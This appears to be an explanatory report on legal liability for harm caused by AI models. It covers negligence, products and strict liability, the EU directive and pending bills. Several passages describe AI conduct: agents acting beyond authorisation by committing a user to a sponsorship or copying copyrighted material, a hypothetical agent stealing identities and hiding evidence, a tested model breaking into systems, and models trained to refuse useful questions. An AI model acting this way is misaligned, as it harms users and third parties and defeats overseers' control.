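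State governments have also sued. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued it in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of deception. The states allege that OpenAI presented its products as safe, particularly to parents, when they were harmful, and that it released successive models without enough safety testing, despite warnings from insiders. Several themes in the complaints concern children, including the collection of their data without proper consent. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

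States can generally seek penalties for misleading consumers without proving, as a negligence claim requires, that carelessness injured a particular person, so they avoid much of the difficulty of proving causation. But the penalties are for a gap between a company's claims and its conduct, which a developer could close by testing more or by promising less. Iowa also brings a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, and the states cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages but remain separate, so nine state courts, including Florida's, may give different answers to much the same questions.

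### How a court would judge a testing decision

Proving that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for only a week would not be enough for the Raines to show negligence. They would also have to say what a careful developer would have done with more time, such as simulating weeks of conversation with a user who mentions suicide. A jury would then have to decide whether skipping such tests was unreasonable.

Lawyers on both sides would probably begin with what other developers do. The omission would look careless if OpenAI's rivals routinely ran such tests. If none of them did, OpenAI could offer this as evidence that it had acted reasonably, but it might still lose. The leading authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which Learned Hand, who later wrote the Hand formula, said that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Two tugs were towing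 coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio reports had warned of bad weather, but neither tug had a working receiver, and most tug owners did not supply them. Hand held the tugs responsible anyway, because a receiver cost little compared with the barges and cargo it could save.

Under this rule, frontier developers cannot escape liability just by all cutting their testing. But a plaintiff who asks a jury to find the whole industry negligent needs good evidence that the missing test was available, affordable and effective. It is much harder to show that a particular evaluation would have revealed how a model behaves after months of conversation than to explain the value of a radio in a storm. *The T.J. Hooper* would also help plaintiffs less if courts judged AI developers by the professional standard of customary care, as Choi suggests they might.

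Written standards can supply some of the missing evidence, and *Catastrophic Liability* cites the tugboat case to argue that even voluntary standards carry legal weight. Its main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. But the framework is general, and sets no minimum period of testing and no score that a model must reach. *Catastrophic Liability* recommends adding detailed templates and requiring developers to document how they trade risks against other goals.

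A developer's own documents may provide specific evidence of negligence. California now requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks that describe how they identify catastrophic risks. If a company promised a test in its framework and then skipped it to meet a launch date, a plaintiff could present both facts to the jury.

Statutes can also set the standard of care. Under negligence per se, breaking a safety law can count as a breach of duty, so the plaintiff need not argue about what was reasonable. Plaintiffs make such a claim in four of the eight cases in the motion that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces. Licensing laws may offer another route to liability. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which parents allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing their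 daughter's anti-seizure medication.

Even if the Raines prove that the testing was careless, they must also show that it caused their son's death. That may mean showing that a longer test would have found the problem and that OpenAI would then have delayed or changed the model. Weil thinks that problems of proof like these will defeat many negligence claims, because nobody can trace the cause of an output through a model's weights. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when there is strong evidence of carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), the Second Circuit reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, some courts also presume that the victim would have heeded a warning.

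If judges treat AI cases this way, a developer that skips an obvious test cannot count on avoiding liability because no one knows what the test would have shown. In the previous section's $2 billion example, the developer would pay for all the disasters, not only those that testing would have prevented. But judges can choose whether to relax the rule, so developers cannot predict the outcome with much confidence.

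### The cost of proving carelessness

A plaintiff with a strong case may still find it too expensive to bring. To show that testing was inadequate, lawyers must obtain a developer's internal records and hire experts who can interpret them. Ramakrishnan notes that developers employ a large share of the world's experts, and that many outside specialists used to work for them, hold shares in them or depend on them for access to models. Few of these experts may want to testify against the developers.

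Suppose a family has lost $2 million and has an even chance of recovering it in court. If the case costs $900,000 to bring, including $600,000 to prove carelessness, the family would gain $100,000 on average by suing. Without the need to prove carelessness, it would gain $700,000 on average. The family would then be much more likely to sue and could hold out for a larger settlement.

Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". If a model does something plainly wrong, such as urging a user to kill himself, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without any other evidence that the developer was careless. Courts already reason this way about some accidents. When a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the jury may infer that someone in the warehouse was negligent. The jury would not have to draw that inference about the developer, and the developer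 could counter it with evidence of careful testing. Ramakrishnan also mentions a stronger version, in which the developer would have to prove it had taken care.

Courts would need to decide what counts as a malfunction. They could ask whether the model's behaviour would be a crime or intentional tort if a human did it, whether it violated a clear public expectation of safety, or whether it went against the developer's intentions for the model. A developer might try to avoid the last test by keeping its stated intentions vague, but Ramakrishnan would also count intentions that the developer was negligent not to have.

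The doctrine would lead more victims to sue, so a developer would expect to pay for a larger share of the harm. But a jury that has just read a chatbot's messages encouraging a suicide may give little weight to the developer's testing records. If juries nearly always found for the plaintiff, the rule would approach strict liability for malfunctions, and the developer would lose the protection from liability that negligence law offers for taking due care. It would still benefit from any testing that made malfunctions rarer.

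### Is a model a product?

Products liability could also help plaintiffs by focusing on the model instead of the developer's conduct. Under California's standard jury instruction on design defects, a plaintiff who shows that the design was a substantial factor in the harm wins unless the defendant proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and how much that design would have cost.

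Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The *Garcia* judge treated Character.AI as a product, and a Missouri appeals court decided in 2025 that the ride-hailing app Lyft was one. In 2023, a California trial judge ruled that social media platforms are not products, but let negligence claims against them continue. The coordinated cases against OpenAI may force California's courts to decide the question for AI. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes them as traditional product claims about a new technology, in which plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous.

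Ramakrishnan worries that calling a model a product would confuse juries about testing. A developer chooses a model's general instructions, so jurors can reasonably ask whether it should have designed them differently. But developers largely discover a model's weights by trial and error during training, and a dangerous tendency in the weights may not correspond to any design choice. If the complaint is that the developer failed to look for the tendency before release, or failed to monitor users, asking about "an alternative design" is a roundabout way to judge it. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor who favours products liability for AI, argues that plaintiffs can cite poor testing in a product claim too. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks the product framework will sometimes distort how jurors weigh poor testing.

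Even if courts classify models as products, people would still have to prove negligence if they were injured through stolen weights, most internal use, or weights published without a commercial motive, because in those cases the developer has not sold or commercially distributed anything.

### Blaming the model's autonomy

As AI agents do more on their own, developers and users may argue that the agent is responsible for what it did. Nobody can sue the agent, which has no legal personality and no money. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for this, and the developer can say that it supplied a general-purpose tool. Both say the agent acted independently, and the copyright owner may have nobody to hold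 responsible.

A 2025 California statute, Assembly Bill 316, bars a defendant in a civil case that developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. It took effect in January 2026.

The statute creates no new duty, and the plaintiff must still prove the claim. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that other people were at fault or contend that the harm was unforeseeable. A developer that cannot plead that the model acted by itself may therefore plead that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do. But that defence depends on what reasonable testing would have revealed, so a developer that tested very little will have difficulty using it. Choi gave the autonomy argument little weight even under ordinary negligence law, so the statute may mainly make the outcome more certain.

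### Europe's new product rules

European law settles some questions that American courts have left open. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

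If another company builds an application on a frontier model, a person harmed by the application can sue its maker. The model's developer can also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component. A company that substantially modifies a model outside the original developer's control takes on a manufacturer's liability. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity.

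Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss of data not used professionally. The directive covers some psychological harm that American negligence law leaves out. But it does not cover purely financial loss, so the fraud victim Ramakrishnan describes would need another legal basis for a claim in Europe too.

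The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. For an AI developer, this could include test results and records of the decision to release. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The presumption about malfunctions resembles what Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law.

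Courts must also help claimants when technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove. If a claimant still cannot prove exactly what was wrong with a model after disclosure, but can show that a defect is likely, the court presumes the defect. It can presume a causal link on the same basis. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence does not depend on what the manufacturer knew, so a developer cannot strengthen it by declining to run an existing test. To use the defence, the manufacturer must meet this standard for as long as it controls the product. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers and can update it may therefore have to keep up with new testing methods after release.

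Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into effect through national law. Victims sue under that law, and if their government is late, they normally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. National laws may also differ. For example, states can withhold the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, subject to conditions.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that do depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. People who lose money to fraud by a careless developer's AI agent, or who face discrimination by an AI system, must therefore rely mainly on national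 liability rules and other legislation, without the proposed help with proof.

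## Should developers pay only when they were careless?

Under American negligence law, a careful developer is not liable, however much harm its model does. Weil would make developers strictly liable for the special dangers of frontier AI. Ramakrishnan would keep the requirement of carelessness but make it easier to prove. The two positions partly overlap, because Ramakrishnan is open to a narrow form of strict products liability for egregious behaviour, such as a chatbot that confirms a user's psychotic delusions. They disagree mainly about cases where a developer took every standard precaution and still caused harm, and cases where people misuse a model.

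### Can the release itself be careless?

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law already applies strict liability to both, because they are uncommon and can badly hurt other people even when everyone is careful. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, also favours strict liability, arguing that AI's creators admit they do not know what their technology can do.

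Weil objects that courts judging negligence look only for missing standard precautions, much as they ask whether a driver was speeding but not whether his trip was worth the risk. Suppose a developer runs all the standard tests and releases its model, and a criminal then gets around the safeguards and uses the model for a huge internet scam. Weil expects the developer to escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail.

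In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil adds that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". In those cases, a plaintiff can't point to a precaution the developer failed to take. The responsible decision may be to delay releasing the model until safety methods improve. Weil thinks developers will give that option proper weight only if they must pay for harm even when they followed best practice.

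Ramakrishnan answers that a court can treat the release as the careless act. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court said in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case in which a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground, Lord Reid wrote that if cricket could not be played there without substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". Under California's standard instruction, jurors decide what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation, so they can conclude that such a person would not have released the model. Ramakrishnan also thinks a developer would be unwise to tell a jury that nobody could have prevented its model's behaviour, because that argument would invite punitive damages for releasing the model anyway.

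Under these precedents a court could find a release negligent, but they do not make that likely. Few general-purpose models will be too harmful for anyone to use. The cricket club won its case because the risk was small. The Restatement also allows judges to reject, on policy grounds, a claim that merely making a product was negligent.

Ramakrishnan also looked for AI developers that had defended themselves by pleading that the harm was unpredictable, and found none. Developers plead instead that they took reasonable precautions. In its answer in *Raine*, for example, OpenAI says that GPT-4o passed thorough testing, including tests concerning users' mental health. But Weil expects this defence to succeed. A jury that accepts it may never consider whether a well-tested model was still too dangerous to release.

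If courts judged releases the way Ramakrishnan describes, the two rules would have similar effects. In the earlier $2 billion example, the release was worth $50 million but cost society $60 million, so a jury that weighed the whole release would find it careless, and strict liability would also deter it. The rules would still differ in who weighs the benefits against the costs. Weil prefers to leave this to developers, who know more about their systems than any regulator and would have their own money at stake. Ramakrishnan objects that a developer's calculation leaves out much of the good its model does.

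### Benefits that nobody pays the developer for

A developer under strict liability pays for the harm its model does but earns money from only part of the good. It earns nothing from independent researchers who study its published weights, or from the millions of people who are safer because somebody used a model to find and fix a security flaw. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability therefore suppresses useful activities, and that the problem is worst for general-purpose technologies, which tend to benefit many people besides their buyers.

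Suppose the release in the $2 billion example would bring outsiders another $30 million. Society would now gain $20 million from it. But under strict liability the developer would still lose $10 million, so it would not release the system.

An English court answered companies' complaints about the expense of strict liability as early as 1880, reasoning in *Powell v. Fall* that if a dangerous machine does not earn enough to pay for the damage it does, the public is better off without it. Weil argues similarly that if AI's benefits exceed its risks, customers will pay higher prices to cover the damages, and releases will continue at roughly the same pace. This works only for benefits to customers, because strangers who benefit do not pay the higher prices. For benefits to strangers, both Weil and Shavell recommend subsidies. A $30 million grant would make the release in the example worthwhile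 again.

Ramakrishnan doubts that subsidies would work, because developers also make many smaller decisions about what a model does. Suppose that answering a certain kind of coding question earns the developer $1 million and brings other people $5 million in benefits, but also helps criminals do $3 million of damage. Society gains $3 million overall if the model answers. Under strict liability, however, the developer loses $2 million, so it trains the model to refuse. The $30 million grant does not change this, because the developer receives it whether or not the model answers. Only a subsidy for that kind of answer would help, and legislatures are unlikely to write the thousands of subsidies needed to cover all such decisions.

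The same reasoning applies to questions about safe doses of a common medicine, which some users might ask to harm themselves. It also applies to choosing a market, because some people who use consumer chatbots are mentally ill. A developer that had to pay for every resulting injury might prefer to sell only to businesses, even if the two markets were otherwise equally profitable.

Two things weaken this argument. A negligence rule protects useful answers only if courts count benefits to outsiders, and on Perry's reading of the Hand formula they traditionally do not. Strict liability also seldom makes defendants pay for all the harm they cause. If victims recovered only 30% of the harm in the $2 billion example, the developer would release the model without the extra testing, expect to pay $30 million in damages, and come out $20 million ahead. Strict liability can therefore deter too little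 because victims don't recover all their losses, or too much because developers aren't rewarded for all the benefits they create. Neither Weil nor Ramakrishnan measures which effect is larger for frontier models, and the answer probably varies from one use to another.

Safety research benefits everyone, including a developer's competitors. Weil concedes that developers will do too little of it even if they expect to pay for all the harm they cause, and suggests prizes and public funding. So strict liability may lead a developer to use the safety methods it has, but gives it too little reason to invent methods that its rivals would also use.

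### When somebody else misuses the model

Ramakrishnan thinks hardly any court would make a developer pay merely because its model was useful to a wrongdoer, such as a beginner who learned enough programming from it to break into a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, or a criminal who used its efficient e-mailing to spread far more malicious software. Nor should a developer pay automatically if a university carelessly adapts a sound model to diagnose rare diseases and harms a patient.

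American courts have declined to hold the makers of sound components strictly liable when another company builds those components into a defective product, partly because a component maker cannot insure against dangers it has no way of knowing about. A frontier AI developer knows even less about what its customers will do. Someone who makes software for a self-driving car can list most of the ways people might misuse it, but nobody can do so for a model that writes code, gives medical advice and negotiates contracts.

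These examples count against a rule that makes developers pay for every harm their models help to cause. Weil's rule is narrower, because a person who carries out an abnormally dangerous activity is liable only for foreseeable harm that comes from what makes the activity dangerous. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, is narrower still on misuse. In Weil's illustration, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides the evidence. The developer would be liable if the agent's conduct would be a tort had a human done it, and if neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. The beginner who learns to rob wallets intends to rob them, so the bill would not make the developer liable in that case.

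Some torts depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, a test that is hard to apply when an AI system caused the harm. The Rhode Island bill would presume that the system had whatever state of mind a judge or jury would infer from the same conduct by a human. The defendant could rebut the presumption.

Strict liability could even encourage developers to publish their models' weights, which is riskier than selling access. A developer that sells access keeps records of how people use its model, and victims can obtain them. If it publishes the weights instead, the victims of a cyberattack may never be able to show which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan observes that developers have this incentive under negligence too, but there they must also fear that a jury will consider publication careless. Under strict liability, the method of release makes no difference once somebody proves that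 the model caused the harm.

### Which systems are abnormally dangerous?

Strict liability for abnormal dangers requires someone to define them. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems an obvious candidate, but Ramakrishnan sees no natural boundary between that model, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, and one that can find them only in simple code. The models differ in how much harm they are likely to do, and so in how good a reason a developer needs for releasing them. A court would weigh the same factors under negligence. Which models count as abnormally dangerous may also change. Once attackers have powerful hacking tools anyway, publishing another one may help defenders more than it helps criminals.

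Existing doctrine is a further obstacle to strict liability, because under the Third Restatement an activity in common use cannot be abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that within a year and a half Chinese developers would publish models as good at hacking as Anthropic's newest. If he is right, courts will find it harder to call such models uncommon as more people acquire them. Legislatures can avoid this problem because they can apply strict liability to any activity they choose.

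Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, thinks the OpenAI break-ins of July 2026 show why developers should face strict liability. OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards, which led to at least four intrusions. The company took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the one at Hugging Face. Strict liability would spare judges and juries from having to work out from the latest research which precautions were reasonable. OpenAI was running the model itself, so this example also avoids the objection that courts rarely apply strict liability to things that have left their maker's possession.

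Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered activities that threaten physical harm, and the data known to have leaked by late July was fairly harmless. Dropping the carelessness requirement would not by itself help a company whose only loss was the cost of investigating an intrusion. The law would also have to recognise that kind of loss, and it could do so under negligence too.

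The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about risks from advanced AI, proposes to define the danger mainly by its results. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that state legislators can copy. A frontier developer would be strictly liable if its AI model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure, in one event or over any twelve months. Judges would not have to classify a model's abilities in the abstract, because the damage would be evidence of what it could do.

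But with these thresholds, a small difference in harm can change what victims' families have to prove. If a failure killed 99 people and met none of the other conditions, their families would still have to prove carelessness or a defect. One more death would remove that burden for all of them. The bill also applies strict liability to disasters that may be too large for the developer to pay for. In those cases, as the next section explains, strict liability can give the developer less reason to be careful than a negligence rule does.

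### What victims can find out

The Future of Life Institute also argues that "victims can't prove what they can't see", because a few companies hold the evidence about design, training and safety decisions. Under Ramakrishnan's remedy, described in the previous section, a model's plainly wrong behaviour would be enough to take a case to a jury. Ramakrishnan adds that courts can judge a developer without understanding its neural network, just as they judge careless drivers without understanding how the brain works. In cases about car designs, they look at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to sell and the accident rate.

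Negligence suits can also reveal more about a company than strict liability suits, because a plaintiff who must prove carelessness has to uncover the company's internal arguments and publicise its failings. Under strict liability, a plaintiff could win without doing so. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that investigations by plaintiffs' lawyers have helped bring about car recalls, and that companies fear harm to their reputation more than paying damages.

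This argument favours negligence, but Ramakrishnan gives it limited weight. It seems wrong to make someone with a good claim bear extra expense and uncertainty so that the public can learn about a company. The public may also lose little information, because proof of bad conduct tends to increase damages even when the plaintiff does not need it to win. The prospect of higher damages has given the families suing OpenAI a reason to investigate, and many allege that the company rushed its safety testing.

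### Different rules for different harms

Choosing between the two rules may be a mistake. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that negligence, products liability, strict liability and special legislation should each govern some uses of AI or some kinds of harm. They think it would usually be unworkable to treat all AI as a product, to treat all of it as a service, or to grant general immunity. In their view, most of the supposed difficulty of suing over an opaque system disappears under existing standards, which concern what the defendant did or how safe the design was. They see a harder problem in getting courts to apply several rules to what looks like one technology, because tort law has been moving towards a single standard of care for centuries.

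Ramakrishnan's examples give this some support. It seems reasonable for a developer to pay without proof of fault if its chatbot urges a user to kill himself, but much less reasonable if a medical chatbot suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The same model may do both, though, so the developer would have to plan for several standards at once, and lawyers would argue over which one applied.

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes dividing cases by the relationship between user and agent. If the user controls each step, the agent is a tool, and the ordinary rules on defects and warnings apply. If the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, courts can borrow from the law on independent contractors. If the agent acts outside what the user authorised, courts can borrow from the rules on employees who stray from their duties, and from strict products liability.

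One of Yao's cases concerns a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised it to contact people, and Yao would decide whether that covered spending so much mainly from the log of what the man and the agent wrote and did. A developer would then have reason to keep good logs and to make its agents ask before committing a user to anything large. These precautions are narrower than testing a model for every danger, but a court could check them fairly easily.

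### What the bills would change

By October 2026, Congress and the White House faced this question. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, and that experts warn American law may not cover rogue agents. Eastland (2026) expects in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the policy will cause conflict over who pays.

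The broadest federal bill is the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* of 2025. According to Durbin and Hawley's summary, individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general could sue developers in federal court under rules taken from products liability. If the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a company that deploys the AI system could be sued instead. The bill would also apply to new lawsuits over harm that occurred before it became law, which might compensate people but could not make anyone test a model that is already on the market.

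In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act. The draft combines negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). It also contains a separate duty of care for chatbot developers, which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. According to an account Ramakrishnan quotes, that duty covers "foreseeable harm to users", so it may do little for people who don't use the chatbot.

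The Future of Life Institute's second model bill would classify frontier models as products under state law. The table compares these proposals with the Rhode Island bill and with current negligence law.

| Rule or proposal | Who pays | Standard | Which harms | What care earns the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence today | Anyone whose carelessness caused the harm | Carelessness | Mostly injury and property damage | Freedom from liability |
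| Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers that substantially modify a system or deliberately misuse it | Defective design, failure to warn, broken warranty, or an unreasonably dangerous product | Harm to businesses and consumers | Evidence that the design and warnings were adequate |
| Blackburn's draft, as Barnes & Thornburg describe it | Much the same as the AI LEAD Act | Negligence, strict liability or broken warranty | Injury, property damage, financial loss, reputation and psychological anguish | A defence to negligence claims only |
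| Weil's Rhode Island bill | The developer, if users and intermediaries are innocent | Strict, if the conduct would be a tort in a human | Whatever that tort covers | No defence |
| Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill | Frontier developers only | Strict | Catastrophes above the thresholds | No defence |
| Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* | Frontier developers, distributors and deployers | Existing products liability, with extra factors for the court | Whatever state product law covers | Evidence that the model was not defective |

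Of these proposals, the Future of Life Institute's product bill deals most directly with how developers test. A court would have to consider whether the people who attacked the model to find its flaws had enough independence, expertise, time and access, and whether the developer had tested its controls in realistic conditions and tested again after making the model more capable. The allegation of rushed testing in *Raine* would clearly be relevant to these factors.

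Under the same bill, developers would have to keep their test results and incident reports for at least six years, and a judge could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. This addresses much of the complaint that victims cannot see inside the laboratory, while still requiring courts to examine what the developer did. Following a regulation or an industry standard would not defeat a claim by itself. The bill specifies what a court will consider but not how much testing is enough.

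Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, under both civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators from both parties argued that such liability would give companies more reason to combat attacks by rogue agents. This liability could also give a victim like Hugging Face a claim that negligence law may not.

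The other is the CLAIM Act, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when their agents cause harm. This is close to Weil's concern with strangers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that on the day Trahan released the draft, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for "catastrophic" AI risks.

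States have also passed or considered narrower laws. California lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Legislators in Michigan and Florida have proposed similar rights for children, with punitive damages in Michigan and up to $10,000 per violation in Florida.

### Would federal law displace the states?

A federal statute could override state rules, including stricter ones. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, has supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation. He fears that developers would have to follow dozens of inconsistent liability rules, and that judges lack the expertise to apply them. Weil replies that strict liability is the rule least likely to cause this problem because it does not require specific precautions, so developers have no conflicting requirements to reconcile. Weil's reply is weaker if some states adopt strict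 liability and others keep negligence, since a developer that releases one model nationwide would still have to predict how much it will owe in each state.

The AI LEAD Act would override only state laws that conflict with it, and would allow stronger ones. Blackburn's draft would preserve "generally applicable law", including common law, although some of its parts would override conflicting state rules. A bipartisan draft described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* would go further by stopping states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Ordinary negligence law would probably survive such a ban because it applies to everyone, but a state law that imposed strict liability on frontier developers alone would be much more vulnerable.

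None of these federal proposals had become law by the November 2026 elections. Bills that the current Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Facts, predictions and values

Some of this dispute is factual. Investigators could examine serious AI incidents and record how many a known test would have prevented. If most happened because developers skipped such tests, negligence law would cover most of these incidents, provided that victims could prove the tests were skipped. Weil's argument would be much stronger if most came from behaviour that no existing test reveals. The size of AI's unrewarded benefits is also a factual question, but a harder one, because it has to be answered separately for medical advice, hacking tools and every other use.

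Weil and Ramakrishnan each forecast whether judges will let juries find a developer negligent for deciding to release an AI system. The coordinated California cases may begin to test these forecasts, but for now a developer cannot rely on either.

Such evidence cannot show who ought to bear the loss when a careful developer's model injures a stranger. Someone who believes that a company should pay for the risks it profits from has reason to favour strict liability even if it doesn't change how developers test their models. Ramakrishnan mostly sets aside fairness between the developer and the injured person, partly because both the law and ordinary moral thought are divided about it, and concentrates on preventing harm and preserving benefits. That is also a choice of values, because it leaves some injured people without compensation so that others can keep a useful service.

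A government fund could compensate those people without making careful developers liable. Ramakrishnan sees a case for one, perhaps as part of wider economic reforms if AI causes mass unemployment, but doubts that it should cover only injuries from AI. If taxpayers financed it, the fund would give developers no extra reason to delay a risky release.

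## What if the harm is larger than the developer can pay?

A developer is judgment-proof if its assets and insurance are too small to cover the damages a court could order it to pay. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the developer, an even bigger one costs it nothing more, so the threat of damages gives it no reason to prevent the extra harm. After the worst disasters, there might be no working courts to sue in.

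When a developer can pay for any harm it causes, strict liability and an accurate negligence rule lead it to take the same amount of care. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better when the developer could go bankrupt. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a powerful model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage. The other is considerably more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might save the company, because a jury could find that it was careful.

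Ramakrishnan thinks even a modest improvement in those odds would be a significant incentive, given the stakes. But a developer can lose only its own assets. If the safer release raised the chance of escaping liability by 20 percentage points, this would be worth $1 billion to a developer with $500 billion in assets, but only $10 million to one with $5 billion. The smaller developer could easily earn more than that from the dangerous release.

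### A $5 billion company and a $200 billion disaster

A footnote in Ramakrishnan's article gives a more detailed example. A developer has assets of $5 billion, and its model has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. It can reduce that risk with one of three safety programmes, which cost $10 million, $50 million and $200 million. The last three columns of the table show the total the developer would expect to pay for safety and damages.

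| Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Total cost to society | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost, negligence with due care at $50m | Developer's cost, negligence with due care at $200m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4,000m | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| $10m | 1% | $2,010m | $60m | $60m | $60m |
| $50m | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m | $50m | $75m |
| $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m | $200m | $200m |

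Society does best with the $200 million programme. Under strict liability, the developer does best with the $10 million one, because a disaster would cost it $5 billion instead of $200 billion. The $50 million programme would cost it another $40 million and save it only $25 million in expected damages.

A negligence rule improves on this if the court sets due care at $50 million. The developer owes nothing if it complies, and complying is $10 million cheaper than running the smallest programme and risking a lawsuit. But if the court demands the best programme, which costs $200 million, the developer goes back to spending $10 million and takes weaker precautions than it would under the $50 million standard.

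Ramakrishnan writes that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the larger programmes, depending on how closely courts track the reductions in risk. The figures support this only for the $50 million programme. Even with no precautions, the developer expects to lose 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million, so it will not spend $200 million under any rule that can take only its assets.

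The case for the $50 million programme is also fragile. The developer would abandon the programme if the chance of a jury finding it at fault despite the spending exceeded 40%, which might well be so when jurors are looking back on a $200 billion disaster. It would also abandon the programme if courts made a careless developer pay only for the half of the disasters that the larger programme would have prevented.

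A richer developer has more to lose. Under negligence, it would comply with a $50 million standard if it had more than $4 billion, but under strict liability it would spend that much only if it had more than $8 billion. For the $200 million programme, the thresholds are $30 billion under negligence and $37.5 billion under strict liability. Ramakrishnan is therefore partly right, because negligence can make a developer that might go bankrupt take more care than strict liability would, but a developer far below the thresholds will not take the best precautions under either rule.

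Calculations like these leave out how companies make decisions. Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence, a developer's lawyers can tell its managers that good testing might save the company after a disaster. They cannot say this under strict liability, so businesspeople and programmers who worry less about legal risk may make the decision instead.

### How much do developers have to lose?

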